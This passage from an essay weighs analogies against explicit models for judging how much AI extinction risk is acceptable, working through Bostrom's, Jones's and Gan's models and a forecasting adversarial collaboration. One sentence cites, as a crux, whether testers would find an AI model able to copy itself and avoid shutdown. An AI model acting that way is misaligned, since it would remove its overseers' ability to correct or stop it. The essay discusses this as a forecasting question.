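A *direct model* is a calculation or causal account of the AI decision itself, with its assumptions stated. A reader who finds the 1,400 years in Bostrom's simplest model absurd can change it to 60 and see the threshold drop from 97 to 33 percent. The surgery comparison has no such number to change, so a reader who doubts it can only reject it or offer another comparison.

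Other people can also find a model's mistakes. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, extended an economist's model to ask when pausing AI is worthwhile. In August 2025 he added a notice that a coding error had distorted one table. The program had returned an option that was better than nearby options but not the best overall. In the corrected results, some pause is best in certain cases.

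A direct model lets readers vary only the assumptions that the modeller wrote down. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that earlier economic models assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, and leave out what it would gain by harming or helping them. Bostrom's model has a similar gap, because readers can change the life expectancies in it, but it doesn't include whether anyone consented to the launch.

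### Does the ethical assumption fix the answer?

Bostrom's paper is a good test of Barnett's proposal because it uses a model to defend an analogy. Oliver Habryka thought the model contributed little to the conclusion. He argued that if humanity should gamble as much as it takes on immortality for people now alive, and only AI can provide it, then gambling on AI obviously follows. He called the rest "just fancy dress-up work". He thought a persuasive paper would have stated its ethical assumption at the start and explained how much the conclusion depended on it.

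Bostrom asked how the paper could state its focus on existing people more prominently than in its title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka answered that existing people care about humanity's future too, so readers can't tell from the title that the calculation leaves that future out. Bostrom again defended examining one view at a time, which he said is standard practice in philosophy, especially for a view with a long pedigree. He had examined the opposite view in the same way in papers such as *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and he considered that view even further from how governments make decisions. Another reader said that people often justify AGI research by what it could do for the living, which makes a view focused on existing people worth examining.

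A small addition to Bostrom's simplest model, which weighs 1,400 years of life against 40, shows how much depends on the assumption. As an illustration, let *F* be the value someone places on humanity's later future, measured in years of life per living person. Suppose that this future is safe if a launch succeeds, equally safe if nobody ever launches, and lost if a launch kills everyone. Launching is then better than never launching if

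(1 − *x*)(1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*, which is the same as *x* < (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + *F*).

The middle column of the table illustrates *F* with the estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future and the assumption that each would live for 80 years.

| *F*, in years per living person | Weight of a future person compared with a living one | Threshold risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 97% |
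| 1,000 | One in 100,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | One in 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | One in 1,000 | 1.3% |
| 100 million | Equal | One in 74,000 |

Even a very slight concern for each future person lowers Bostrom's 97 percent to a figure close to the 10 percent risk on the doubtful plane. Habryka was therefore right that the ethical assumption matters enormously, but he went too far in dismissing the rest. Even with *F* at zero, the threshold depends on whether medicine would add centuries of life or only decades. Most of the paper is also about when to launch, and the waiting times in Bostrom's basic timing model range from zero to 58 years.

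The new formula also makes a questionable assumption, that humanity's later future is worth the same with or without superintelligence. Suppose something other than superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of destroying that future, and a successful launch would remove the danger. With *F* at 100,000, the threshold rises from 1.3 to 11 percent. If success would instead double the value of the later future, perhaps because later generations would live longer too, the threshold is 50 percent. Both figures still come from comparing a launch now with no launch ever, and a later, safer launch might bring the same benefits.

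### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model for a different purpose from Bostrom's. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of economic growth. He first supposes that AI would raise everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

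By a standard estimate, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year carries a 1 percent chance of losing that, which is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. It also raises consumption by 10 percent, so people should keep running it. As they get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. They should stop once it reaches ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

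How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. People should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but taking a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, extra consumption loses value so fast that even infinite wealth could not raise well-being above a fixed ceiling. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the AI were twice as dangerous, they should never start, even with *γ* at 1, because each year's risk would be as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, while consumption would grow by only 10 percent.

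In a second model, people take the risk once, and success raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year or makes consumption infinite immediately. Jones also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| *γ* | Faster growth | Infinite consumption | Faster growth and half the death rate |
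|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If *γ* is 2 or 3, longer lives justify taking far more existential risk than unlimited wealth does. Jones explains that lower death rates are "in the same units" as existential risk, whereas consumption adds utility only up to a ceiling.

This supports part of Bostrom's argument, because a large benefit to health can justify a large risk even in a model whose author started from economic growth. The surgery comparison would stop being a good guide if AI made people rich without helping them live longer. In that case, the acceptable risk in the model would be a few percent at most for anyone with a *γ* of 2 or 3.

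The 29 percent in the table is lower than Bostrom's thresholds partly because Jones discounts the future. In Bostrom's simplest model, doubling everyone's remaining years would give a threshold of 50 percent. Jones adds a 1 percent discount rate to the 1 percent death rate, so halving the death rate reduces the combined rate only from 2 to 1.5 percent a year. This reduction accounts for 25 of the 29 points, and faster growth accounts for most of the rest.

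Giving more weight to the future has opposite effects in Jones's model, depending on whether AI extends lives. If it doesn't, the acceptable risk falls, from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with infinite consumption and *γ* at 2. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because all future generations would live longer too. In the formula with *F*, concern for the future always reduces the acceptable risk. The results differ because they depend on whether success improves the later future or only leaves it intact. People reasoning from the analogy of a plane or an operation would not have thought to ask which is true.

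Jones names two things that his model omits. The first is that delay might make AI safer, in which case his calculations apply only once the risk can't be reduced any further. The second is that many people think a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies is worse than the death of a tenth of the population, while his model treats them as equivalent. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), one reason to separate them is that people can partly make up for individual deaths by having children.

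*The Economics of p(doom)* found that society should usually refuse risky AI. As with Jones's model, this conclusion holds if well-being has a ceiling and can be reversed if it doesn't. The two models use the same family of formulas for the value of consumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be. Economists estimate the key number in these formulas from ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time. Nobody knows whether that number also describes how much risk of extinction humanity should accept, and the paper calls this "uncharted territory".

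### Does explicit argument bring people together?

Even a model that states every assumption needs a figure for the risk, and people can argue about that figure in detail without agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the findings in 2024 in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

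The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned group were experts in the field. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

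They were forecasting the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The discussion explained little of even this small change in estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them either.

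One of the best cruxes was whether an organisation that tests AI models would find one that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

The two groups agreed about some things. Both thought AI had about a 90 percent chance of surpassing people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, compared with 40 percent for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

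Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting points behind the disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. These are rival reference classes, so after eight weeks of explicit argument the participants again faced the kind of choice that models were supposed to replace.

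The sample was small. The institute had also picked people because they disagreed strongly, so most disputes about AI may be easier to narrow. The experiment had no group that argued only by analogy, so it can't show whether detailed argument works better. People who disagree on the odds can still agree on what to do. One sceptic thought a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high".

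Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars about whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. About 34 percent described some change, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theories, but some had learned when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did.

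### What analogies are still for

The best argument for replacing analogies is that people can use a model to find out what they disagree about. Anna and Ben traded four comparisons and could not agree about AI even after settling on a 4 percent risk. If they accept Bostrom's other figures and compare launching with never launching, the choice depends on whether *F* is above or below 32,600 years per living person. Another airport analogy won't help them agree on *F*, and they may never agree on it.

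Some of Barnett's readers defended analogies on practical grounds. One argued that most people need something concrete, and that a side that gave up analogies would lose to a side that kept them. The same reader proposed that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a plausible rival and explain why the first fits better. That would make public debate fairer, but these practical arguments only support using analogies to communicate, not relying on them as evidence.

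A stronger reason to keep analogies is that they can help people decide what to include in a model. For example, Bostrom's patient might wait for a more skilful surgeon, which leads naturally to a model in which the risk falls over time.

Jones (2025) writes that the question in his title, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, seemed too open-ended for standard economics until he thought of Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those infected. Jones doesn't rely on this analogy, since the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. But it gave him the idea of treating extinction as a risk of death to people now alive, and of pricing that risk as governments already do.

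American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. In the model's baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about a decade from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until the danger has passed. That share rises to 29.5 percent if people also value one future generation as large as the present one.

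Jones then ran the model ten million times with different values for the main assumptions. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The fire insurance analogy was used to argue for a "modest investment" in safety research, whereas with the model Jones can give reasons for spending much more and identify the cases where nothing should be spent.

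Everyday judgements can help test a finished model. When *γ* is 1 or less, Jones's formula implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. He calls this "unappealing" and prefers higher values of *γ*, as most economists do. The case of the medieval king and his elixir tests Bostrom's model in the same way.

This kind of test is easy to abuse, because anyone can adjust a model until it gives the answer they want. One safeguard is to check what the adjustment implies in other cases. Someone who accepts Bostrom's other figures but would refuse a 10 percent risk could explain the refusal by setting *F* at 12,200 or more. But at 12,200, cutting the risk of extinction from any cause by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about 12 years of every living person's life. Few people would give up that much. Anyone who refuses the 10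 percent risk but wouldn't give up those years probably has some other reason for refusing, such as the lack of consent or doubt about the 1,400 years, and should put that reason into their argument instead.

Analogies can also help explain a result after a model has produced it. Jones (2025) uses one in a set of slides to explain why growth alone justifies so little risk, writing that "we do not need a 4th flat screen TV". The example makes it easy to see that each extra purchase adds less value, but the percentages still come from the formula.

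*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is unusually clear about the separate roles of its model and its analogy. The economist Li Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger AI. A regulator wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Gan compares this to a mountain expedition with a safety rule and a limited spell of good weather, and calls the comparison "a reading aid, not part of the argument".

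The climb illustrates two sources of danger in the model, since each day spent high up is risky and so is each new stretch of the ascent. But nothing in the climb corresponds to the growth in the laboratory's computing power while it waits. In Gan's main scenario, computing power quadruples in a year. A laboratory that spent the first year on safety could then follow its original research schedule a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into more safety work.

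The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Gan takes a starting estimate of that productivity from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, under which development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Keeping both promises would require safety research to be at least 57 percent as productive as that estimate. A policy of learning first and catching up later would require somewhat more, and would leave an 8 percent risk at the lowest productivity for which it works. Waiting at base camp for a year doesn't make climbers four times as strong, so someone who argued from the climb alone would have no reason to expect this result.
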